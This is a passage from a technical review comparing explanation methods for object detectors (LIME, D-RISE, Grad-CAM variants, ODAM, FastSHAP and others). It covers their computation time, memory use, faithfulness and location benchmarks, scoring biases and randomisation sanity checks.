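Dividing the D-RISE times by the number of masks gives fairly similar results: 36 ms per mask on FCOS, 50 ms in ODExAI and 31 ms on YOLOv4. All three are well above 10 ms, perhaps partly because making and applying a mask also takes time. In ODExAI, D-RISE took almost exactly as long on YOLOX as on Faster R-CNN, although the two detectors work quite differently. This suggests that much of the time was spent outside the detector.

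Novello and colleagues report that on ResNet-50, an image classifier, LIME took 6.5 seconds per image, KernelSHAP 4.1 seconds and Grad-CAM++ 0.13 seconds. LIME was therefore about 50 times slower than Grad-CAM++, the activation method. Novello and colleagues' YOLOv4 timings of 31 to 38 ms per mask suggest that on a detector, LIME's 1,000 masks would take roughly 31 to 38 seconds, plus the time to divide the image into superpixels and fit the linear formula.

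Xiang and colleagues also published a table of times for PIEDet and five other methods, but its units need care. The caption gives seconds, and the entry for D-RISE on the low-light photographs of ExDark is 38,769, which would be nearly 11 hours for one explanation. The numbers make more sense as totals for the whole test set of 1,467 images. Divided that way, they come to:

| Method | Seconds per image on ExDark |
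|---|---|
| PIEDet | 0.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.3 |
| ODAM | 1.4 |
| Score-CAM | 7.5 |
| D-RISE | 26.4 |

Even these figures probably include the time for the insertion and deletion tests, which run the detector many times for each heatmap. PIEDet runs at 137 frames a second and gets its map from the same forward pass, so 0.9 seconds is over 100 times what it should need. Adding the same test time to every method shrinks the ratios between them. D-RISE took 8 to 42 times as long as Grad-CAM or ODAM across the three datasets in the table, compared with roughly 160 to 230 times as long as G-CAME in ODExAI.

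### Why a fast method can take 2 ms or half a second

G-CAME takes half a second, more than 200 times as long as ODAM's 2 ms, although both methods need only one backward pass per box. The T4 GPU is slower than the RTX 3090, but not nearly 200 times slower.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each timing includes. The D-RISE figure on FCOS implies about 36 ms for each masked run, so 2 ms can hardly include running the detector. It must be the extra time needed to explain a detection that already exists. ODAM adds little time at that point because it uses the feature pyramid, so the gradient passes back only through the detector's head and not the much larger backbone. A timing that starts from the photograph also includes the forward pass and may include loading the image, enlarging the map and copying it from the GPU. G-CAME also has to build a Gaussian mask for every channel.

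The software also affects the measured time. On ResNet-50 classifiers, Novello and colleagues measured 127 ms for Grad-CAM++, while Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, measured about 20 ms for Grad-CAM, which needs nearly the same computation. The two teams used different GPUs and different explanation libraries. The ratio between two methods' times is therefore more informative when both times come from the same study. Anyone planning a live system has to time the whole path from camera to screen.

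The most extreme ratio in the literature also shrinks when the detector run and all the boxes are counted. D-RISE takes three minutes for all the boxes in an image, which is 90,000 times the 2 ms that ODAM takes for one box. For an image with 20 boxes, one detector run of 36 ms and 20 ODAM maps would take 76 ms, making D-RISE about 2,400 times slower.

### Memory

Gradient methods can need far more memory than the detector itself. In the PIEDet comparison, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and ODAM each used about 9.4 GB of GPU memory on ExDark, while D-RISE, Score-CAM and PIEDet used about 1 GB. Computing gradients requires keeping the intermediate results of the forward pass, which an ordinary detector run can discard layer by layer. A drone or a camera with a small processor may have room for 1 GB but not 9.4 GB. A program that needs gradients only as far back as the feature pyramid could avoid storing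 the backbone's results and would use less memory.

In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in memory use. They used an NVIDIA A40 GPU to explain a classifier for prostate cancer in small tiles of scanned tissue. Occlusion, which masks one region at a time, used 36 GB of memory, while HiResCAM used 1.6 GB and CAM 1.1 GB. The most likely reason is that the software processed many masked copies at once. Larger batches keep the GPU busy and shorten the total time, but each copy takes up memory. A masking method can run in 1 GB if it processes a few copies at a time.

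Occlusion was the slowest, at 1.06 seconds per tile, compared with 0.08 for HiResCAM and 0.04 for CAM. That is 27 minutes for a slide with 1,499 tiles, compared with about two minutes for HiResCAM and one for CAM. After Krebs and colleagues switched to their own version of HiResCAM, explaining all 87 slides took 2 hours instead of 3.3 days. The wait had been slowing down each round of development with the pathologist, although the work did not involve video.

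### Getting more from fewer masks

The simplest way to speed up a masking method is to use fewer masks, but this lowers the quality of the explanations. In *D-CRISP*, Andres and Del Ser measured the loss on YOLOv8 with COCO photographs by cutting the number of masks from 5,000 to 500. They compared D-RISE, which makes its masks from a random grid; D-CLOSE and D-MFPP, which hide superpixels of several sizes; and their own method, D-CRISP, which mixes the two kinds of mask.

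| Method | Deletion, 5,000 masks (lower is better) | Deletion, 500 masks | Pointing game, 5,000 masks (higher is better) | Pointing game, 500 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.228 | 0.255 | 91.1% | 73.6% |
| D-CLOSE | 0.139 | 0.146 | 97.4% | 96.1% |
| D-MFPP | 0.118 | 0.137 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| D-CRISP, 25% random masks | 0.119 | 0.139 | 97.4% | 91.5% |
| D-CRISP, 75% random masks | 0.144 | 0.181 | 96.8% | 81.9% |

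The superpixel methods with 500 masks beat D-RISE with 5,000 on both measures. Superpixels follow the outlines in the picture, so a mask is more likely to hide a whole part of an object and leave the rest visible. Choosing masks well can therefore save more time than using a faster GPU.

Superpixel masks add to the time per image because the software has to make new ones for each image. Random grid masks don't depend on the image, so they can be reused. Making 5,000 of them took Andres and Del Ser about 78 seconds, or 16 ms each, which is twice as long as a run of YOLOv8 in the PIEDet measurements. D-CRISP reuses its random masks and makes only the rest for each image. Out of 5,000 masks, the version with 25% random masks still needs 3,750 new ones per image. The version with 75% needs only 1,250, but it loses much more accuracy when the total is cut to 500. Andres and Del Ser's time comparison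 covers only making the masks. When the detector runs take most of the time, D-CRISP has little advantage over D-MFPP, which scored as well or better with 500 masks.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extracts more information from each masked run. It measures how strongly the score depends statistically on whether a patch is visible. A patch gets a value near zero if the scores have the same distribution whether it is visible or hidden. Sobol attribution, an earlier method based on variance, needs about d + 2 times as many runs for a comparable error, where d is the number of patches. For the 7 × 7 grid that Novello and colleagues used on classifiers, that is about 51 times as many runs.

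On YOLOv4, HSIC took 34 seconds and D-RISE took 155. HSIC had a better insertion score (0.658 against 0.634) and a worse deletion score (0.088 against 0.074), so it was faster with little loss in measured quality. But HSIC values can't be negative, so a patch that lowers the detector's score can get the same value as one that raises it.

KernelSHAP can use fewer model runs, and still keep the sign of each attribution, by pairing each random mask with its opposite, which hides exactly what the original shows. On tabular census, news and bankruptcy data, Jethani and colleagues found that pairing reduced the runs needed for a given accuracy from 1,200–2,000 to 250–1,000. At 10 ms per run, even 250 runs take 2.5 seconds, or 75 frames at 30 frames per second.

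### Shapley estimates from a single pass

FastSHAP moves the masking from the moment of explanation to an earlier training stage. Jethani and colleagues train a second network, the explainer, that takes an image and outputs an estimated Shapley value for every region and class in one forward pass. Nobody has to compute true Shapley values for it to learn from. Training repeatedly picks an image, a class and a random set S of visible regions, and adjusts the explainer to reduce

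error = [ f(S) − f(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]²

where f(S) is the model's score with only S visible, f(∅) is the score with nothing visible, and the sum adds the explainer's values φᵢ for the regions in S. The sets come up as often as KernelSHAP's weights dictate.

The dog made of two superpixels shows why this leads to Shapley values. The head alone scored 0.8, the body alone scored 0.4, and the two values have to add up to 0.9. The Shapley values, 0.65 for the head and 0.25 for the body, are each off by 0.15, for a total squared error of 0.045. Values of 0.70 and 0.20 would be off by 0.10 and 0.20, for a total of 0.05. Any other split of the 0.9 also gives a larger error than the Shapley values, so training pushes the explainer towards them.

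On a V100 GPU, FastSHAP took 2.4 ms per image, Grad-CAM about 20 ms and KernelSHAP between 27 and 65 seconds. FastSHAP also had to be trained first, which took 2.4 hours on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and 11.6 hours on the larger CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, FastSHAP's total time, including training, falls below KernelSHAP's after about 130 images and below Grad-CAM's after about 560,000, which is a little over five hours of video at 30 frames a second.

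These were image classifiers with a fixed list of ten classes. A detector returns a varying number of boxes, so an explainer for it would also need the chosen box as an input, and its training would need a rule for matching boxes in masked images. Retraining the detector would mean retraining the explainer. The explainer's map is also a prediction, so it may be least reliable on images unlike those it was trained on, where a reviewer is most likely to want an explanation.

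Hogan and Aouf (2025), in *DetDSHAP*, took a different route for detectors on drones. DetDSHAP needs no second network and no masks. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector once and save the inputs and outputs of its activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers.
2. Keep the candidate boxes whose IoU with the target box is at least 0.7, and set the rest to zero.
3. Pass credit for the remaining output backwards through every layer to the pixels.

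The third step uses rules from DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks. DeepSHAP compares each activation with its value on a reference input and multiplies the credit by the change in output divided by the change in input. Suppose a neuron's input rises from 0 to 5 and its output rises from 0 to 3, then levels off. The gradient at 5 is zero, but the ratio is 3/5, so the neuron still passes on credit. The ratio becomes unstable when the change in input is close to zero, so Hogan and Aouf then use the ordinary gradient.

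DetDSHAP maps show both positive and negative contributions, and the method works on YOLOv5 and YOLOv11. It can also explain an object that the detector failed to report, if one of the discarded candidates overlaps it enough. Like ODAM, it needs a backward pass for each box, but this pass goes through the whole network. The FastSHAP timings give an idea of how long this takes. On ResNet-50, DeepSHAP took 0.32 to 0.36 seconds per image, which is 14 to 20 times as long as Grad-CAM. That is much faster than KernelSHAP but still lasts about ten frames at 30 frames per second.

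Hogan and Aouf also use the explanations to speed up the detector. They add up the size of each filter's contributions over a batch of images, remove the filters with the smallest totals and retrain the network briefly to recover accuracy. A smaller detector leaves more of the 33 ms for explanations and makes every masked run faster.

### Running explanations beside the video stream

An explanation can take longer than 33 ms if the detector doesn't wait for it. Stanescu and colleagues built a system in which a headset sends its camera images to a desktop computer, which runs YOLO and LayerCAM and sends back about four heatmaps a second. The display keeps its full frame rate because it runs independently of the desktop's processing. The headset projects each heatmap onto the surfaces in the room as red points, which fade after a few seconds.

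A system that produces four maps a second gives a new map every seven or eight frames of a 30-frame-per-second video. A delay of 250 ms hardly matters for tins on a pantry shelf, one of the scenes in the study. A car at 50 km/h, however, moves 3.5 metres in that time and nearly 140 metres during a 10-second LIME run. The system therefore has to store the frame with its explanation and show the two together, or the heatmap will appear over the wrong part of the road.

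Masked runs can also use the GPU's spare time. With a 10 ms detector, 23 ms of each frame are free, enough for two masked images. That makes 60 masked images a second, so 1,000 masks take about 17 seconds without dropping a frame. This only works if the software can interrupt the masking when a new frame arrives.

### Masking only the flagged detections

The two kinds of method can share the work. An activation method makes a quick map for every detection that needs one, and a masking method examines only the detections that a rule or a reviewer has flagged, for instance because the confidence is low or the map peaks outside the box. How many flagged images a GPU can handle in an hour is 3,600 divided by the seconds each one takes:

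| Masking method | Time per image | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, 1,000 masks at an assumed 10 ms | 10 s | 360 |
| HSIC, as measured on YOLOv4 | 34 s | 106 |
| D-RISE, 2,000 masks, as measured on YOLOX | 99 s | 36 |
| D-RISE, 5,000 masks, as measured on FCOS | 180 s | 20 |
| BSED, 24,000 masks at an assumed 10 ms | 240 s | 15 |

LIME could explain about 360 images an hour at 10 ms per mask, but only about 100 at the 31 to 38 ms measured on YOLOv4. If the GPU also runs the detector on live video, it would have time for about 216 images an hour at 10 ms per mask. Several flagged boxes in the same image count as one image.

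A video with five objects in every frame produces 540,000 detections an hour. One GPU running LIME at 10 ms per mask could explain 360 of them, or one in 1,500. But most of the detections are repeats of the same objects. If each object stays in view for 10 seconds, only 1,800 different objects appear in an hour, and a tracker that links the boxes from frame to frame could send one frame of each flagged object for masking. The GPU could then explain one object in five with LIME, or one in 90 with D-RISE at three minutes per image.

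Flags arrive at irregular intervals, so a queue builds up when the system runs close to capacity. If flags arrive at random and each takes exactly 10 seconds, capacity is 360 flags an hour. Queueing theory then gives an average wait before masking starts of 5 seconds at 180 flags an hour (50% of capacity) and 45 seconds at 324 (90%). A reviewer who needs answers within a minute therefore needs the rate to stay well under 360 flags an hour.

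If a quick map wrongly looks normal, a flagging rule based on that map will never select the detection for masking. Reserving part of LIME's capacity for detections picked at random lets the reviewer estimate how often this happens. At 10 ms per mask, a tenth of that capacity allows 36 random picks an hour. A fault that affects one unflagged detection in 100 would then turn up about once every three hours, provided that the masking test can detect it.

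## Benchmarks of location accuracy and faithfulness

Masking methods take seconds or minutes, so they are worth using only if they produce better heatmaps than activation methods. Nguyen and colleagues used their ODExAI benchmark to compare the activation method G-CAME with two masking methods, D-CLOSE and D-RISE. G-CAME located objects better but was less faithful to the detector. Other studies rank the two families differently, partly because they test other activation methods and partly because the scores are biased towards some kinds of map.

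### The ODExAI results

ODExAI covers two detectors, YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, and two sets of photographs, COCO and PASCAL VOC 2012. The last column is the overall faithfulness score, calculated as the insertion area minus the deletion area.

| Photographs, detector | Method | Pointing game | Energy-based pointing game | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
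| COCO, YOLOX | G-CAME | 94.31% | 67.16% | 0.703 | 0.059 | 0.644 |
| | D-CLOSE | 87.86% | 35.45% | 0.908 | 0.027 | 0.881 |
| | D-RISE | 86.55% | 18.47% | 0.812 | 0.043 | 0.769 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | G-CAME | 96.13% | 70.11% | 0.718 | 0.169 | 0.549 |
| | D-CLOSE | 88.49% | 36.13% | 0.912 | 0.049 | 0.863 |
| | D-RISE | 84.12% | 20.74% | 0.867 | 0.152 | 0.715 |
| VOC, YOLOX | G-CAME | 93.96% | 58.39% | 0.512 | 0.183 | 0.329 |
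| | D-CLOSE | 81.48% | 29.23% | 0.804 | 0.128 | 0.676 |
| | D-RISE | 79.01% | 28.11% | 0.775 | 0.103 | 0.672 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | G-CAME | 95.13% | 57.84% | 0.534 | 0.284 | 0.250 |
| | D-CLOSE | 82.94% | 31.84% | 0.826 | 0.171 | 0.655 |
| | D-RISE | 80.11% | 29.94% | 0.783 | 0.206 | 0.577 |

G-CAME had the best location scores and the worst faithfulness score in all four settings. Most of the faithfulness gap comes from insertion. With YOLOX on COCO, G-CAME trailed D-CLOSE by 0.205 on insertion but by only 0.032 on deletion. Removing G-CAME's top pixels made the detector lose the object quickly, but restoring them recovered the detection more slowly than restoring D-CLOSE's did. A map confined to the middle of the object would produce this pattern if the detector also depends on the object's outline or surroundings.

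The more general reason Nguyen and colleagues give is that masking methods directly measure what happens when part of the image is hidden, while activation methods infer importance from aggregated activations and may miss the features that mattered. That argument would apply to every activation method, but they tested only one, and they didn't test LIME. D-CLOSE hides superpixels, as LIME does, but neither D-CLOSE nor D-RISE fits a linear formula as LIME does, so the results are only indirect evidence about LIME. The benchmark is unlikely to be biased against G-CAME, since one of G-CAME's developers co-wrote it.

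ODExAI's sparsity score is hard to reconcile with its other scores. Sparsity is a map's highest value divided by its average, after rescaling to between 0 and 1. With YOLOX on COCO, it was 25.0 for D-CLOSE, 4.4 for D-RISE and 2.8 for G-CAME. At 2.8, the average pixel has about 35% of the maximum value. For 67% of such a map to fall inside the box, the box would have to cover nearly a quarter of the image, which is large for COCO. Either the test favoured large objects, or the software processed the maps differently for the two scores.

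### Other activation methods

Zhao and Chan tested their own activation method, ODAM, on FCOS, and it matched or beat D-RISE on both location and faithfulness. Xiang and colleagues provide a more independent comparison, because they included ODAM as a competitor to their own detector, PIEDet. They used low-light photographs (ExDark), real hazy street scenes (RTTS) and photographs with artificial fog (VOC2012-FOG). In these tests, insertion and deletion track the confidence in the class.

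| Photographs | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Pointing game | Energy-based pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExDark | Grad-CAM | 0.076 | 0.577 | 27.0% | 15.3% |
| | Score-CAM | 0.107 | 0.469 | 40.5% | 39.7% |
| | D-RISE | 0.070 | 0.394 | 46.2% | 12.7% |
| | ODAM | 0.191 | 0.357 | 41.2% | 35.6% |
| RTTS | Grad-CAM | 0.039 | 0.327 | 16.3% | 8.8% |
| | Score-CAM | 0.032 | 0.355 | 15.7% | 14.8% |
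| | D-RISE | 0.066 | 0.278 | 37.3% | 7.3% |
| | ODAM | 0.090 | 0.271 | 18.5% | 17.4% |
| VOC2012-FOG | Grad-CAM | 0.154 | 0.563 | 46.1% | 33.1% |
| | Score-CAM | 0.201 | 0.537 | 66.2% | 64.6% |
| | D-RISE | 0.267 | 0.423 | 75.5% | 29.5% |
| | ODAM | 0.300 | 0.384 | 66.4% | 54.6% |

ODAM was more faithful than D-RISE on all three datasets but had a lower pointing game score, the reverse of the ODExAI pattern. Xiang and colleagues also repeated the insertion and deletion tests while tracking the position of the box instead of the class. ODAM beat D-RISE in five of those six comparisons and lost narrowly on insertion for RTTS.

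Among the activation methods, Score-CAM's results are the most like G-CAME's. It put the largest share of its heat on objects in two of the three sets, but its faithfulness scores were well below ODAM's. Grad-CAM scored badly on nearly everything. The trade-off in ODExAI therefore seems specific to certain activation methods rather than common to all of them. ODAM's faithfulness also depends on the detector and the test, since it scored below even Grad-CAM++ on insertion when Yamauchi ran it on Faster R-CNN.

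Xiang and colleagues scored one map per class, which removed one of ODAM's advantages because distinguishing two objects of the same class, such as two dogs, did not improve a method's score. They also excluded detections with the wrong class, or with a confidence or IoU of 0.5 or less.

The raw numbers can't be compared between studies because the photographs, the detectors and the rules for tracking a detection all differed. Only the order of the methods within each study is informative. In the PIEDet tests, insertion minus deletion was negative for every method, including −0.165 for ODAM on ExDark, while the lowest value in ODExAI was 0.250.

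### Small vehicles seen from the air

*Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery* (Ben Hassine, 2025), a student project with the German Aerospace Center (DLR), shows how an activation map can fail on small objects and how to fix it. Ben Hassine trained YOLOv11 on EAGLE, which contains 748 aerial photographs with 215,986 labelled vehicles, some only 20 to 100 pixels in size.

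Ben Hassine first applied Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to the confidence of one box, using the feature maps just below the output. As in YOLOX, the gradient there is non-zero in only one or a few cells, so HiResCAM produced a small blob near the centre of the box and Grad-CAM produced a noisy map. Enlarging the grid by interpolation also ignores which pixels influence each cell, and in a network with a feature pyramid those pixels can form an irregular area.

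Ben Hassine's own method, receptive-field HiResCAM, replaces the interpolation:

1. Compute the HiResCAM map and keep the cells with non-zero values.
2. For each of these cells, compute the gradient of its activations with respect to every pixel in the image. This shows which pixels affect the cell and how strongly.
3. Blur the result, multiply it by the cell's HiResCAM value and add up the maps of all the cells.
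4. Repeat this for every candidate box whose IoU with the target is above 0.45, and average the maps, weighted by confidence.

The scores below are insertion minus deletion for three example images. In Ben Hassine's table for the second image, the differences are one column out of place, so they are recalculated here from the insertion and deletion areas.

| Image | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Receptive-field HiResCAM | D-RISE | D-CLOSE |
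|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.163 | −0.174 | 0.869 | 0.865 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.362 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.863 |
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.040 | 0.589 | 0.393 | 0.595 |

Three images are too few to rank the best methods, but these methods did much better than the two ordinary activation methods, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. All the methods used the same network and feature maps, so much of the failure came from how Grad-CAM and HiResCAM project the map back onto the image.

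On objects this small, however, a faithfulness score mostly measures location. A vehicle 40 pixels square covers only 0.4% of a 640 × 640 image. If a map ranks the vehicle's pixels first, the deletion test removes the vehicle, and the insertion test restores it, almost at once. The order of the pixels within the vehicle, which would show whether the roof matters more than the windscreen, hardly changes the score. This may be why three quite different methods scored within 0.01 of each other on the first two images.

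Ben Hassine also ran SODEx, which applies LIME to detectors, and judged its maps coarser and less faithful, but did not score them.

### A comparison that includes LIME

Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) scored LIME in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*. They trained YOLOv8 for two industrial settings. In the first, a person shares a workspace with a robot arm, and each image contains at most one person and one gripper. In the second, a robot assembles battery kits on a table, often with several identical batteries in view. LIME used about 100 superpixels and 1,000 masked images, while D-RISE and its predecessor for classifiers, RISE, used 5,000 masks.

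D-Deletion modifies the deletion test to count only boxes that overlap enough with the original box. The ordinary test, applied to a detector, tracks the highest score of any box with the right class. If the image shows two people and the test hides one, that score stays high because the detector still finds the other.

| Object | Method | Deletion | D-Deletion | Pointing game | Energy-based pointing game |
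|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | LIME | 0.076 | 0.063 | 100% | 35.0% |
| | RISE | 0.183 | 0.124 | 75% | 19.1% |
| | D-RISE | 0.126 | 0.082 | 87.5% | 20.4% |
| Gripper | LIME | 0.469 | 0.032 | 100% | 2.2% |
| | RISE | 0.264 | 0.006 | 100% | 1.1% |
| | D-RISE | 0.278 | 0.006 | 100% | 1.1% |
| Single battery | LIME | 0.755 | 0.281 | 31.9% | 2.5% |
| | RISE | 0.766 | 0.436 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | D-RISE | 0.621 | 0.031 | 100% | 2.1% |

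LIME scored best on every measure for the person but worse than D-RISE on both deletion tests for the small gripper. With 100 superpixels in a 1280 × 720 image, each covers about 96 × 96 pixels, so a small object shares its superpixel with the background. Andres and colleagues also attribute the difference to object size.

The battery comparison tests the choice of target score as much as the method. LIME and RISE explained the class, so they produced one map for all the batteries, while D-RISE matched each battery's own box. D-RISE's ordinary deletion score was still poor, at 0.621, because the remaining batteries kept the class score high. Its D-Deletion score of 0.031 shows that the map found the right battery. LIME can also explain a single box with a matching rule like the one in SODEx, but Andres and colleagues did not test that version.

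The datasets are very small, which makes small differences unreliable. The workspace results come from 18 test images, and the battery results come from all seven images in the set, with none held back to test on unseen scenes. D-RISE's average D-Deletion for the battery kits is 0.034 in one of the paper's tables and 0.043 in another, apparently with the same 5,000 masks. D-MFPP, the superpixel version of D-RISE that Andres and colleagues introduced, also scored 0.043, so the battery results don't show which of the two is more faithful. D-MFPP did have a clear advantage in the workspace when both methods used only 500 masks, scoring 0.051 against D-RISE's 0.070.

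Andres and colleagues' simplest masking method uses no feature maps, but it still scored well on location and poorly on faithfulness. It slides a 32-pixel square across the image and records how much the detection worsens at each position. In the workspace images, 97.7% of its heat fell inside the box, against 10.7% for D-RISE, but its D-Deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.232, against 0.044 for D-RISE. It also produced no explanations for the people, probably because hiding a small part of a large object barely changes the detection. Its averages exclude these failures.

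### Biases in the scores

Deletion and insertion tests may favour masking methods because the two work similarly. D-RISE and the ODExAI tests, for example, both black out parts of the image and rerun the detector. An activation method works from the intact image, so its map may reflect what the detector used there but poorly predict how the detector reacts to black patches. Zhao and Chan deleted pixels by replacing them with random values, which matches D-RISE's masks less closely. This might be one reason an activation method did better in their tests.

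The fill may matter less than this suggests. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten explanation methods on image classifiers using new scores based on masking. The trends were consistent whether pixels were replaced with black, blur or noise. The study didn't test detectors, and masking an image to explain it is still similar to masking it to score the explanation, whatever the fill.

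The energy-based pointing game has the opposite bias, because D-RISE maps have no natural zero. In the earlier example of a dog made of two superpixels, D-RISE gave 0.85 to the head, 0.65 to the body and 0.525 to lawn that had no effect. Suppose the head and body each cover 5% of the image and the lawn covers the rest. The share of the map on the dog is then

(0.05 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.65) / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.65 + 0.90 × 0.525) = 13.7%

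Subtracting 0.525 from every pixel raises the share to 100% but does not change the order of the pixels, so the pointing game, insertion and deletion scores stay the same. Rescaling a real map so that its lowest value is zero removes only part of this constant, because random noise pushes a few pixels well below the typical background. D-RISE's low energy-based scores, such as 18.47% in ODExAI, are therefore weak evidence that it highlights the wrong places.

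The same score favours G-CAME because its Gaussian mask removes heat far from the detection, even if the detector used those areas. In the paper that introduced G-CAME, Nguyen and colleagues compared it with D-RISE on tiny objects, which cover at most 0.5% of the image. G-CAME put 26.1% of its heat inside the box, while D-RISE put 0.9% there, hardly more than a uniform map would.

Placing the same Gaussian blob on every detection, without any feature maps, and scoring the result would show how much of G-CAME's advantage comes from the mask. If the blob did about as well as G-CAME, the location scores would provide little information about the detector. The ODExAI paper proposes something similar as future work, a "skill score" that measures how far a method improves on a deliberately poor reference.

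Elisha and colleagues also object that insertion, deletion and the pointing game test explanations of why the model chose a class, when people often want to know why it chose that class over a similar one. Suppose a classifier gives an image 0.7 for "husky" and 0.2 for "shih-tzu". Removing the pixels that one map highlights lowers both scores to 0.1. Removing those that a second map highlights lowers "husky" to 0.2 and raises "shih-tzu" to 0.4. The first map scores better on deletion, but the second better shows what separates the two breeds. Elisha and colleagues propose tracking the difference between the two class scores instead. For a detector, the same approach could test an explanation of why a vehicle is a truck and not a bus.

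### Randomisation tests

A heatmap should at least depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that people can't judge this by eye, and proposed two tests for it. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced images that looked very similar to the output of some explanation methods.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares each new heatmap with the original. A heatmap that stays the same while the network loses everything it learned can't help anyone find faults in that network.

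The second test randomises the data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method that gives the same heatmap for both networks can't be explaining the relationship between images and labels. Its heatmap of a CT scan, for example, would look the same even if the network had been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

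Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's output by a Grad-CAM map. These results depend on the similarity measure, though. Under SSIM, which compares the visual structure of two images, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

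Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change completely with the weights and still highlight the wrong places in the trained network, as Grad-CAM did when it marked the body wall on chest scans. Eigen-CAM would fail the first part of the model test because it does not use the layers after the one it is computed from. LIME should pass almost automatically, since it is fitted to the model's outputs, so the tests are of little use for comparing it with Grad-CAM.

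In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0. They used Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one) and a smoothed version of each. For 15 COCO images, they judged the maps from randomised detectors on six visual criteria. Each combination of detector and method gained a point if, for example, the map's texture changed, and lost one if the map still highlighted only the detected object.

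All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5 and the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1, because a checkerboard pattern persisted after randomisation. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. Part of the reason is that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation discards nothing and becomes an ordinary gradient. No method failed the data test, which used an SSD trained on sonar images of marine debris.

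They didn't test LIME, D-RISE or any activation method, so their ranking of detectors may not hold for those methods. With D-RISE, Andres and colleagues did find large differences between detectors. Its D-Deletion score was 0.044 on the medium version of YOLOv8 and 0.229 on the small one, a wider gap than between LIME and D-RISE in the same workspace. But a lower score on one detector doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation, because a detector that loses objects easily will have low deletion scores with almost any map.

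Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome of the model test also depends on the images. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit. Their maps will then look alike even if the explanation method works correctly.

To avoid this, they designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. Plain gradients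 did the same, so the test no longer distinguished the two methods.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore doubt that randomisation tests are strict enough to rank explanation methods. Their evidence is example images from two gradient methods on classifiers, but their tasks have an advantage over the benchmarks above. They chose which object determined the label, so they knew where a correct map had to fall and could check it without masking pixels.

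## What LIME shows that an activation map can miss

If a detector puts a box around a seal in a drone photograph of floating ice, an activation map can show where the network responded, but not whether the detector would still find the seal without the ice. LIME tests this directly by masking parts of the image, but published tests on wildlife detectors show that LIME maps can also mislead.

### What activation maps leave out

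An activation map doesn't test what happens when a region is hidden, and gradient-based maps can miss important regions because of saturation. Suppose a detector gives a seal a score of 0.9 when its head, its body or both are visible, and zero when both are hidden. A small change to either part leaves the score at 0.9, so both gradients can be close to zero and the map almost blank. An unweighted LIME fit gives each part a coefficient of 0.45, because hiding one part lowers the score from 0.9 to zero in the half of the masked images where the other part is also hidden.

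Most activation maps also use a ReLU, which removes evidence against a detection. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to replace seals with ice. In some photographs, the detector became more confident about a neighbouring seal, so the seal they removed had apparently been lowering its neighbour's score. A LIME fit for the neighbour could give that seal a negative coefficient, while an activation map with a ReLU would leave it dark.

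Some activation maps understate how much a detector relies on the background. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto tested this in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* with a deliberately biased detector. They trained DETR on photographs, about 70% of which had a square marker just outside the top right corner of the object's box. Its mean average precision was 83.4% on test photographs with the marker and 34.7% without it. In their aeroplane example, Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ highlighted almost the whole box, which would not alert a reader to the marker. Grad-CAM++ and the masking method D-RISE both highlighted the marker but not the aeroplane. An activation map can therefore reveal reliance on the background, and a masking method can give an incomplete explanation.

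The most practical difference is how much access to the detector each method needs. Zhou, Johnston and Bent point out that ecologists often use detectors built by outside collaborators, or hosted services that return only boxes and scores. Unlike activation maps, LIME works on these. Even with full access, the quality of the LayerCAM maps in their study varied with the choice of layer.

### How Det-LIME works

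Zhou, Johnston and Bent developed Det-LIME for photographs that contain many animals of the same species. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels with SLIC, an algorithm that produces compact patches of similar colour. An optional filter discards patches that are uniformly dark.
2. List every detection of the chosen class above a confidence threshold and give each one a weight. In the experiments, each of the K detections in an image had a weight of 1/K.
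3. Hide random sets of superpixels and run the detector on each masked image.
4. In each masked image, find the best match for every original detection and compute a matching score.
5. Add up the weighted matching scores and fit LIME's linear formula to the total.
6. Turn the coefficients into a heatmap concentrated on the boxes, a step known as spatial focusing.

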